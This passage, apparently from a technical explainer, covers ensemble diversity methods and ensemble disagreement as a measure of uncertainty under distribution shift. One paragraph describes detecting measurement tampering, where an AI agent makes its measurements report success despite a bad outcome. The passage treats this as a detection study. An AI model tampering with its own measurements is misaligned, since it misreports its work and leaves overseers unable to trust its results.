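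The researchers compared the methods on six image and text datasets with complete correlations, at mix rates from 0.1 to 1. With a lower bound of 0.1 on the mix rate, ACE did best when the true rate was 0.1. With a lower bound of 0.5, it did best at rates of 0.5 and above and poorly below that. So ACE also depends on the mix rate, but the developer can adjust the lower bound. The validation loss gives some guidance on which bound to choose, because it tends to rise once the bound exceeds the true rate. This signal was strong on synthetic datasets and moderate on realistic ones. However, the researchers chose their cut-off with knowledge of the test results.

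The same study includes ordinary Waterbirds, where the correlation is partial:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |

ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is within the margin of error, and DivDis scored over 80% in its creators' own tests. D-BAT's collapse is harder to reconcile with the 88.7% average accuracy its creators reported. One likely reason is that D-BAT's second member does well only if the first relies on the background. If the first uses a mixture of bird and background, disagreeing with it doesn't teach the second to rely on the bird. When the researchers trained the first member on background labels instead, D-BAT's average accuracy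 rose to 89.6%.

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to language models of 350 million and one billion parameters. The task was to detect measurement tampering, in which an AI agent makes its measurements indicate success when the real outcome is bad. The measurements are always accurate in the trusted training data, so good outcomes and measured successes are completely correlated there. The methods had to separate real successes from fake ones in other data, where about 10% of the apparent successes were fake. ACE did better than DivDis on both datasets. The best method looks for traces of tampering across several measurements, and ACE came within one percentage point of it on one dataset.

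### What each method must be given

Unlabelled data from the shifted distribution show which combinations of features occur in deployment, even if they don't show which feature matters. The gap between 34.8% and 82.4% on the modified Waterbirds is therefore partly due to a difference in data, since the ordinary ensemble's training data included no birds on the wrong background.

DiffDiv, by Scimeca and colleagues, trains the members to disagree on images generated by a diffusion model, so it doesn't need images collected from deployment. It works only if the diffusion model generates combinations that the training images lack, such as a cow on sand.

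Cross-domain ensembles give each member a different cue extracted from the image, such as its edges, instead of using a disagreement term. The method needs no images from the new setting, but a spurious feature visible in several cues can still mislead several members.

| Method | What it needs besides labelled training data |
|---|---|
| D-BAT | Unlabelled images on which the features mostly conflict, and a way to choose a member |
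| DivDis | Unlabelled images on which the features are roughly independent, expected class shares, and a few labels |
| ACE | Unlabelled images with some conflicts, a lower bound on how many, and a way to choose a head |
| DiffDiv | A generator that can combine features in new ways |
| Cross-domain ensembles | A choice of cues that are unlikely to fail together |

### Members that differ in useless ways

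The trick rule in the two-feature example is a general problem for D-BAT. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when it is easier to tell labelled from unlabelled data than to learn a new feature. Using mutual information rules out a complete reversal, but a head could still reverse its answers on half of the unlabelled images, based on something irrelevant such as brightness. Daniels and colleagues list the same weakness for ACE, whose heads may fit the training labels but disagree because of unrelated features.

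Adding members doesn't guarantee that one of them will be good either. In the two-feature example, the three rules other than shape form a diverse set, because any two of them agree on at most one of the two mismatched inputs. If shape is the true feature, the colour rule gets both inputs wrong and the other two rules get one wrong each. Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that, with two classes and n unlabelled inputs, there are always 2n − 1 rules such that no two agree on more than half of the inputs and none is right on more than half.

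These methods often succeed in practice, so something else must lead them to sensible rules. Benoit and colleagues point to the network's architecture and pretraining, which make some rules easier to learn than others. When they varied both on the modified Waterbirds and on Office-Home, the best choice beat the second best by 10 to 20 points. The best choice differed between the two datasets, and a network's accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict it. With the second-best network on the modified Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two or five members, while DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%.

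Another of their experiments shows that the best network also depends on the unlabelled data. They sorted CIFAR-10 images into two classes and selected the training data so that two shortcuts fitted them perfectly. A simple fully connected network favours one of these shortcuts and a ResNet-18 the other. They then trained both with D-BAT on two sets of unlabelled images:

| Unlabelled images | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
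|---|---|---|
| Always contradict the first network's shortcut | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Always contradict the ResNet's shortcut | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each network did well only when the unlabelled images contradicted the shortcut it had learned first. The labelled data were identical throughout, so a developer could not have used them to choose a network.

### Choosing among the members

In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), Teney and colleagues argue that in-distribution performance can't identify the model that will do best out-of-distribution without further assumptions. Labels from the new setting, a person's judgement of heat maps, or a belief about which feature matters can settle the choice, but an ordinary ensemble uses none of these.

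Published results often assume that the right member has been chosen. Benoit and colleagues report the accuracy of the best member, and Daniels and colleagues used test labels to match each head to a feature in the six-dataset comparison. These choices make sense for studying whether a good member exists, but a developer without such labels can't expect the same accuracy.

A few labels can be enough, but only if the candidates disagree on some of the labelled images. When disagreements are rare, a random sample may include none. If the candidates disagree on 10% of the images, for example, the chance of this in a sample of 16 is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. DivDis therefore selects for labelling the images on which its heads differ most. But these images may be unusual, and with several heads, a handful of them may not show which head is best overall.

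### When forced disagreement makes the ensemble worse

Other researchers have trained members to differ on the labelled training data themselves, hoping for more accurate ensembles. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, explain the trade-off with this identity:

ensemble loss = average member loss − diversity

Diversity here means the amount by which averaging improves on the typical member. Increasing it helps only if the typical member gets worse by less than that increase.

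When members make confident, correct predictions, making them disagree noticeably always raises the ensemble's loss. Suppose two members each give the right class a probability of 0.99, so the ensemble's cross-entropy loss is 0.01. Neither probability can rise by more than 0.01, so the members can disagree noticeably only if one falls. If it falls to 0.79, the average is 0.89 and the loss rises to 0.12. Two members at 0.5 can disagree without raising the loss, because one can rise to 0.7 while the other falls to 0.3 and the average stays the same. Large networks are usually confident and right, so disagreement can increase their loss more.

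Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles, most of them with four members, using four ways of encouraging or discouraging diversity. Encouraging it improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Of 134 ensembles of larger networks, such as ResNet-18, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks fell from 71.5% to 70.2% under the strongest setting. The pattern was the same on a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, so the extra diversity didn't help under that mild shift either. Encouraging diversity increased disagreement mostly on inputs that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly.

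Members can also produce diversity that has no value. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, studied ensembles trained to minimise the loss of their averaged prediction directly. Five ResNet-18 networks trained this way reached 62.7% on ImageNet, against 68.1% for five trained separately, even though the averaged prediction is the one the developer will use.

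When members are trained jointly, their errors can offset each other. Suppose the correct value is 10. Two members that both predict 10 have no diversity. If they predict 4 and 16, the average is still 10, but the diversity, measured as the average squared distance from the mean, is 36. The members have learned nothing different about the input, and the ensemble now depends on their errors staying in balance. In tests on tabular data, removing each member's constant offset typically eliminated about half of the diversity of jointly trained ensembles. Dropping some members at test time also harmed these ensembles far more than separately trained ones.

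These findings don't refute D-BAT, DivDis or ACE, which encourage disagreement on unlabelled data and keep the ordinary loss for each member. Abe and colleagues note that the published gains from encouraging diversity come from small networks or from methods with additional training data. But disagreement on unlabelled images also introduces errors wherever the first member was already right, which is a reason to limit it as ACE does. The loss of accuracy on familiar data may be small. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained four-member ensembles of ResNet-18 networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, using the other five classes as unlabelled data, D-BAT scored 91.2% and a deep ensemble scored 92%.

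## How disagreement becomes an uncertainty estimate

An ensemble's average probability can be 0.5 because every member predicts about 0.5, or because half predict close to 0 and half close to 1. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers split an ensemble's uncertainty into the uncertainty in the members' individual predictions and the uncertainty from their disagreement.

### The entropy decomposition

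The entropy of a prediction measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes. For a prediction p with probabilities pₖ for K classes:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of ln K if all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of ln 2, which is 0.693 nats or 1 bit.

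If M members make predictions p₁ to p_M and their mean is p̄, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members, and I is the mutual information. Researchers usually treat the average entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which more data can't remove because the input doesn't determine the label. They treat mutual information as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model is right. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. She may be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or estimate it at 20% but have too little data to trust the estimate.

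The reasoning behind this, as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains it, is that fixing one model essentially removes the epistemic uncertainty. If we knew which member was right, only that member's own entropy would remain. Since we don't know, we average over the members. Mutual information is the rest of the total, and it also equals the members' average divergence from the mean:

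I = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ ln(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ)

The measure of disagreement is zero only if all members make the same prediction, and it can't exceed ln M, where M is the number of members. For two members, the limit is 0.693 nats, however many classes there are.

In the earlier example of a landbird over water, the five members' "waterbird" probabilities (0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2) average 0.4, so the total uncertainty is 0.673 nats. Their average entropy is 0.522, and the mutual information is the difference, 0.151. If all five members gave 0.4, the total uncertainty would be the same but the mutual information would be zero.

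The decomposition is still standard. *probly* (2026), for example, applies it to ten-member ensembles in a benchmark of uncertainty methods. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that five to ten members are a coarse sample of the plausible models. The estimate misses any disagreement with plausible models that no member represents.

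### Four worked cases

| Members' predictions | Mean | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.001, 0.999) and (0.001, 0.999) | (0.001, 0.999) | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.089 | 0.673 | 0.416 |

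In the first row, the two members are certain of opposite classes, so all the uncertainty is disagreement. In the second, both are undecided and there is no disagreement. *JUCAL* (2026), a method that calibrates the two kinds of uncertainty separately, starts from the same contrast. It cautions that the first row's average entropy of zero implies that the input fully determines the label, but members that contradict each other are poor evidence for that. In practice, such a result should usually count as high epistemic uncertainty.

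In the third row, the first class is correct, and both members are confidently wrong. This happens when two members share a shortcut, for example when both classify a landbird over water by its background. Every measure is close to zero, so none of them reveals the error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns of the same problem when members' predictions are highly correlated.

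The last row is the brown dog on grass, with the scores read as probabilities. Both members assign 0.4 to "dog", so that class adds nothing to the mutual information. The mutual information is 0.6 × ln 2, or 0.416, and comes entirely from the 0.6 that one member assigns to "cow" and the other to "camel". The averaged prediction is correct, but the total uncertainty is almost at its three-class maximum of 1.099. A developer who discards uncertain predictions would lose this correct answer, although its probability is only 0.4.

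Because the members use different cues, averaging corrects the prediction for the dog and the mutual information is high. Neither happens when the members share a cue, as in the third row. A developer therefore can't count on disagreement to reveal cases where averaging has failed to remove a shortcut.

Members may also disagree about inputs that belong to none of the classes. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* (2023) explains that training generally doesn't constrain a model's behaviour far from the training data. Given a picture of a shoe, one digit classifier may assign high probability to 2 and another to 7. Averaging their predictions splits the probability between the two digits, so the ensemble avoids its members' overconfidence.

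### Ignorance or conflict

Researchers disagree about what a measure of epistemic uncertainty should capture. Suppose the members of a large ensemble estimate the probability that a bent coin lands heads. In one case, their estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In another, half the members are certain of heads and half are certain of tails.

On the ignorance view, epistemic uncertainty is highest in the first case, because every possible bias of the coin is still equally plausible. On the conflict view, it is highest in the second, because the remaining hypotheses contradict each other completely. Mutual information follows the conflict view:

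| Members' estimates | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues object that mutual information is far lower when nothing is known about the coin's bias than when all but two values have been ruled out. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, consider it well grounded to define epistemic uncertainty as either conflict or ignorance, even though the two-value case has maximal epistemic uncertainty under the first definition and almost none under the second. They also describe a third view, on which epistemic uncertainty depends on how much training data lies near the input. On that view,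 the members' estimates alone aren't enough to determine epistemic uncertainty.

Mutual information also depends on where the estimates lie. It is 0.020 nats when two members give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.062 nats when they give 0.79 and 0.99, although the gap is the same. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues argue that an equal spread should count as equal epistemic uncertainty. One could reply that the second gap matters more, because those two members put the chance of the other class at 21% and 1%.

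The average entropy is also a flawed estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. A model trained on too little data can't reliably estimate how noisy the labels are, so its estimate of the noise also reflects the lack of data. When Wimmer, Sale and colleagues trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available images, the average entropy fell as the data grew in three out of four cases, although the images were no less noisy. When they shrank the images to about 3 × 3 pixels, average entropy rose and accuracy fell sharply, but the mutual information of their deep ensembles stayed very low.

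In practice, the two estimates may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues with twelve methods, including deep ensembles, in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.8 to 0.999, meaning that they ranked inputs similarly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) likewise finds that such quantities can be poor estimators of what people take them to measure, but explains why they can still help in choosing which data to collect.

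### Digits with planted colours

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) suggest in *Trust Me, I Know the Way* that both views are valid and describe different learning situations. If only one rule links the features to the labels, at most one of several ensemble members that contradict each other can have learned it, and the others must have learned spurious patterns. Wimmer et al. therefore expected shortcuts in the training data to produce conflict between members.

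To test this, they sorted handwritten digits into three classes: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9. They added a colour cue to 50%, 95% or 100% of the 10,000 training images, with red for the first class, green for the second and blue for the third. In one version the colour covered the whole image, and in the other it was a single pixel in the top left corner. They then trained deep ensembles of three small convolutional networks and ran them on uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from the training data.

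The table gives the researchers' description of the disagreement on the zeros, along with the accuracy on uncoloured digits from the three training classes after 25 passes through the data. Their plots of disagreement cover only the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence, so typical disagreement may be lower.

| Colour cue | Training images with the cue | Accuracy without colour | Disagreement on zeros |
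|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97% | Varied, seldom complete |
| Whole image | 50% | 95% | Somewhat raised |
| Whole image | 95% | 67% | Near the maximum |
| Whole image | 100% | 41% | Near the maximum for almost every image |
| One pixel | 50% | 87% | Similar to no cue |
| One pixel | 95% | 67% | Raised, but less than with whole-image colour |
| One pixel | 100% | 68% | Falls again later in training |

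With a strong whole-image cue, the members chose different classes with almost full confidence, as in the first worked case. Without a cue, their confidence and disagreement varied from image to image, which is closer to the ignorance view. Ensembles of five also disagreed strongly when the whole image had been coloured.

When every training image had the coloured pixel, the members began to agree again in later passes, which Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann describe as a sort of model collapse. Accuracy on uncoloured digits was only 68% (with a standard error of 11 points over three runs), compared with 97% without a cue. Low disagreement therefore didn't mean the networks had learned to recognise the digits reliably.

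The results fit the researchers' hypothesis, but they don't show that the members relied on different cues, because all three may have relied on colour. In the usual image format a white digit is red, green and blue at once, so a network that relies on colour receives evidence for all three classes, and small differences between the networks could decide which class each one picks. A red zero would be a harder test. Members that share the colour rule would probably all confidently put it in the class of 1 to 3, so the mutual information would be close to zero even though the colour is misleading.

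The researchers also tested uncoloured digits from the training classes, a more direct test of what happens when a spurious feature stops working. The members generally disagreed less on these than on the zeros. But when every training image was coloured, the least confident fifth of the predictions still had high mutual information. The researchers say that a shortcut does not necessarily cause conflict, since all members may learn the same one, and that conflict can have other causes, such as contradictory training data.

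### Uncertainty that more of the same data can't remove

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part of a model's uncertainty that more training data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition can contradict the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The proof uses two kinds of input. All the training data is of the first kind, whose labels are fair coin flips. Inputs of the second kind all share one label, a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model's prediction for the second kind has 0.693 nats of uncertainty. All of it is about the hidden bit, so the mutual information between the bit and the label is also 0.693 nats. More data of the first kind never reduces this uncertainty, but a single label of the second kind removes it.

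Similarly, when the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, a model could tell them apart by the animal or by the background. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data from the same source would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce.

One can defend the usual definition by saying that *some* data must be able to reduce the uncertainty. Young accepts this, but replies that systems in use are often built on the assumption that more of the same data will reduce it. For instance, some respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the deployment distribution. In one of Young's examples, such data slightly increases the epistemic uncertainty.

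The contradiction is exact only if the training source never produces an example that reveals the hidden bit, but rare examples of this kind help little when the dataset is small. If one example in 1,000 reveals the bit, the chance of not having seen one after 100 examples is 0.999¹⁰⁰, so 90% of the uncertainty remains on average. After 1,000 examples, 37% remains, and after 5,000, less than 1% remains.

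### When all members learn the same hedge

Young's second argument is that an ensemble's disagreement may not measure epistemic uncertainty of either sort. One theorem describes when disagreement disappears. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The model can represent the best possible prediction given the available data, and only that prediction minimises the average loss.
2. With enough training, every seed leads to a model arbitrarily close to that prediction.
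3. The measure of disagreement is bounded, changes continuously with the members' predictions, and is zero when they are identical. Mutual information satisfies this.

Under these assumptions the members all converge to the same predictor, so their disagreement goes to zero even if much remains unknown.

Suppose the hidden bit now sets the probability that the label is 1 to either 0.9 or 0.1. A network trains on many such tasks, half with each value of the bit, without any information about the bit. It minimizes its average loss by always predicting 0.5, so every member of the ensemble learns to do that.

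| | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| Estimates from fully trained members | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The ensemble estimates the total uncertainty correctly but attributes all of it to noise, as in the second worked case. For the split to be correct, half the members would have to predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, but each would then have a higher average loss than a member that predicts 0.5.

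Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their mutual information fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

### When the starting parameters set the disagreement

Young's other theorem covers models with more parameters than training examples, so that many settings fit the data perfectly. A small example is a linear model that predicts w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape. Its training inputs are (1, 1), labelled 1, and (−1, −1), labelled −1. Because colour and shape always match, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, which leaves w₁ − w₂ unchanged, until w₁ + w₂ = 1.

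For the mismatched input (1, −1), the prediction is exactly w₁ − w₂. Each member therefore gives the answer that its random starting weights happened to imply, and training has no influence on it. If the starting weights are independent with a standard deviation of α, the variance of the members' predictions is 2α². For any linear model of this kind, the variance at an input x is:

variance = α² ‖Px‖²

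Px is the part of x that lies in directions the training data never vary in. Unfamiliar directions in the input increase the disagreement, as they should. But the scale of the disagreement depends on α, which the developer chooses. In the small example, the variance is 0.02 for α = 0.1 and 2 for α = 1, although the data and the question they leave unanswered are the same.

The correct variance depends on how large the true weights are likely to be. If they have a standard deviation of τ around zero, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value. With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, it is a hundred times too small. Young points to earlier work by Osband and colleagues, in which the members become valid samples of what remains plausible if the starting weights are drawn from a developer's prior beliefs and training stays suitably anchored to them. Ordinary initialisation schemes are not designed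 to represent such beliefs.

### How closely practical ensembles match the theory

The collapse theorem applies most directly to networks that train on many tasks and then make predictions for a new one from a few examples. A deep ensemble trained on one dataset doesn't generally meet the theorem's assumptions. Outside the training distribution, the loss doesn't determine a single prediction, which is why McCoy and colleagues' BERT models could differ so widely on misleading sentences. The assumptions are more plausible for inputs similar to many training examples.

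Young thinks the theorem about starting parameters is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble. But it assumes a linear model, noise-free labels, squared error and training to convergence. Deep networks also learn their features, and they usually see the data in a different order for each seed. Common training choices can also change the result. In the colour and shape example, a penalty on large weights would shrink w₁ − w₂ towards zero in every member, so the disagreement would vanish even though the data still don't determine which feature matters. Young describes practical ensembles as lying between the two theorems, and neither theorem shows how much of the disagreement in those ensembles reflects real uncertainty.

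*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) reaches a related conclusion for a different simplified model, a network with random features in which only the last layer learns. When such networks have more features than training examples, the average of infinitely many of them equals a single infinitely wide network. The variance between members then measures how far a typical member is from that wide network. It therefore indicates how much the prediction would change with a larger model, rather than with more data.

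Some trained networks come close to collapse. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that the members of ensembles of graph neural networks, which process data such as road networks, had different parameters but implemented nearly the same function. They kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and their errors grew, and averaging them improved the log loss there by less than 3%. The architecture appears to contribute, because these networks smooth information across neighbouring points. *Position* (2025), a critique of epistemic uncertainty estimates, cites Fellaji and Pennerath's finding that the estimates of Bayesian networks can also collapse as the models grow, the opposite of what one would expect.

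Members that share one training set also can't show how much the predictions would change with another sample of data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proposes measuring this separately by training an ensemble on each of several resampled datasets. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) compares ensembles of networks that learn to map one function to another, with each ensemble trained on a different dataset. In one setting, an ensemble trained on a single dataset gave a good estimate of the spread of errors across all the datasets, but in another the estimate varied considerably with the dataset.

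### Intervals instead of averages

A credal ensemble keeps the range of its members' predictions instead of averaging them. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. Its prediction is a credal set, which here contains every probability distribution that stays within those intervals. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest.

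For the bent coin, members spread evenly from 0 to 1 produce the same interval as members split between 0 and 1, so both ensembles score 0.693, whereas mutual information gave 0.193 and 0.693 respectively. An interval is also more sensitive to a single unusual member. For the five members that averaged 0.4, the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9, which gives 0.368 nats, compared with 0.151 for mutual information. Some credal methods therefore let the developer discard outliers.

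For the four worked cases, the credal measure gives the same values as mutual information. In particular, two members that share a shortcut and are confidently wrong have an interval of zero width. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, criticise most earlier credal ensembles because their intervals still come mainly from random initialisation. Their own method, CreDRO, also changes what each member learns from:

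1. One member trains only on the half of each batch that has the highest loss.
2. Other members use progressively larger shares, up to a member that uses the whole batch.
3. The lowest and highest probabilities across the members form the intervals.

Members that concentrate on difficult examples stand in for different assumptions about how far the deployment data may differ from the training data. Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and checked whether their uncertainty was higher for images from other datasets. The score below is the chance that a random image from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 test image:

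| Training | Mutual information | Credal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Members differ only in their seed | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| CreDRO | 91.6% | 92.5% |

The intervals and the new training each add about one point. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses CreDRO alongside a method that makes the members more diverse by giving them special starting parameters.

CreDRO's emphasis on difficult examples could help with a partial spurious correlation. Waterbirds on land would tend to have a high loss in a network that classifies by background, so some members would train on them more heavily and might rely more on the bird. If the correlation is complete, the training data contain no such exceptions, so every member can learn the background rule, and the intervals will be narrow when that rule fails.

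## How well disagreement predicts errors under shift

Whether an uncertainty estimate is good depends on its use. One developer may want predictions made with 80% confidence to be right 80% of the time. Another may want to send the least certain predictions to a person, or to get a warning when an input is unlike the training data. Researchers measure performance differently for each use, and an ensemble can do well on one and badly on another.

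### Calibration, selective prediction and out-of-distribution detection

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 50 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 with 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The gap is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.05.

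A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero without being able to tell the classes apart. About 77% of the Waterbirds training images show landbirds, so a model that gave "landbird" a probability of 77% for every image would be perfectly calibrated on that distribution. Researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, which a model can't minimise by making the same prediction for every image.

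Selective prediction withholds the most uncertain predictions, and coverage is the share kept. Suppose we order ten predictions from most to least certain, and the sixth and tenth are wrong. The error rate is 20% at full coverage, 12.5% at 80% coverage and zero at 50%. Averaging the error rate over all ten levels gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is 0.075 here. It would be 0.031 if both errors came last, and 0.2 on average if the order were random. AURC also falls when a model simply makes fewer errors, so it doesn't measure the ranking alone. Another measure is the rank correlation ρ between uncertainty and error, which is 1 if both rank the predictions in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

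Out-of-distribution detection uses uncertainty to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input has higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. If three familiar inputs have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones have 0.3 and 0.5, the unfamiliar input has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing would score 50% on average. AUROC doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right, so a high score doesn't show that the model's uncertainty is high when it makes errors.

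### Corrupted images and unfamiliar data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the comparison that gave deep ensembles much of their reputation under distribution shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. They compared ensembles of ten with several cheaper methods. Temperature scaling adjusts one network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. Across all the corruptions, the ECE was:

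| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's median calibration error was no lower than dropout's, but its upper-quartile error was clearly lower. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration under medium or strong corruption, although Abe and colleagues found in 2022 that larger single networks can match ensembles.

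The results on other kinds of data were less uniform. Ovadia and colleagues trained text classifiers on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on ten others, and only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about the new topics. In predicting ad clicks, the ensemble had a median ECE of 0.100, slightly higher than a single network's 0.097. The researchers also tested classifiers of bacterial DNA on a mix of sequences from the training classes and 60 unfamiliar classes. The ensemble did best, but even its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

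This comparison scored the confidence and entropy of the averaged prediction, not the mutual information between members, so it is more direct evidence for averaging than for using disagreement to warn of errors. The shifts it tested also made the inputs look unusual, whereas a photograph that breaks a spurious correlation, such as one of a cow on sand, can be sharp.

### Members that share most of their parameters

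BatchEnsemble reduces the cost of an ensemble by giving all members the same weight matrix W in each layer. Member i multiplies every entry of W by one number for its row and one for its column:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

The vectors rᵢ and sᵢ hold these numbers, and ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, each member of a deep ensemble has 262,144 weights of its own, while each BatchEnsemble member adds 1,024.

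In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the strongest corruptions and on photographs of house numbers. Their measure of disagreement is equivalent to mutual information.

| Method | Accuracy, corrupted images | ECE, corrupted images | Disagreement, corrupted images | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
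| One network | 55.8% | 0.323 | – | 89.3% |
| Dropout | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 | 88.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 | 88.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 | 92.4% |

BatchEnsemble misclassified 45% of the corrupted images, yet its members hardly disagreed on them. The deep ensemble's members disagreed more than four times as much, at 0.037, even on ordinary test images, where the ensemble was 95.2% accurate. BatchEnsemble's members agreed because they were nearly the same model. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, their predictions and parameters were almost identical.

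The deep ensemble's disagreement increased as the images became less familiar, from 0.037 on ordinary images to 0.176 on corrupted ones and 0.277 on house numbers. It was better calibrated than the alternatives but still not well calibrated on corrupted images, where its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their tests of ten-member ensembles of small networks on tabular data and time series, BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles. They suspect that convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image, make it hard for BatchEnsemble's members to differ. But they acknowledge that this doesn't explain Zamyatin and colleagues' result with digits, which came from a network without convolutions.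 Zamyatin and colleagues attribute BatchEnsemble's better results in its original paper largely to bigger networks and longer training.

Blørstad and colleagues created a shift by keeping extreme values of two influential features out of the training data. Their results for Californian house prices show that disagreement can detect a shift without measuring the size of the error. The squared errors below come from the approximate errors they report:

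| Method | Mean squared error under shift | Variance between members | Total predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | About 0.29 | – | 0.044 |
| BatchEnsemble | About 0.03 | 0.073 | 0.111 |
| Deep ensemble | About 0.03 | 0.386 | 0.417 |

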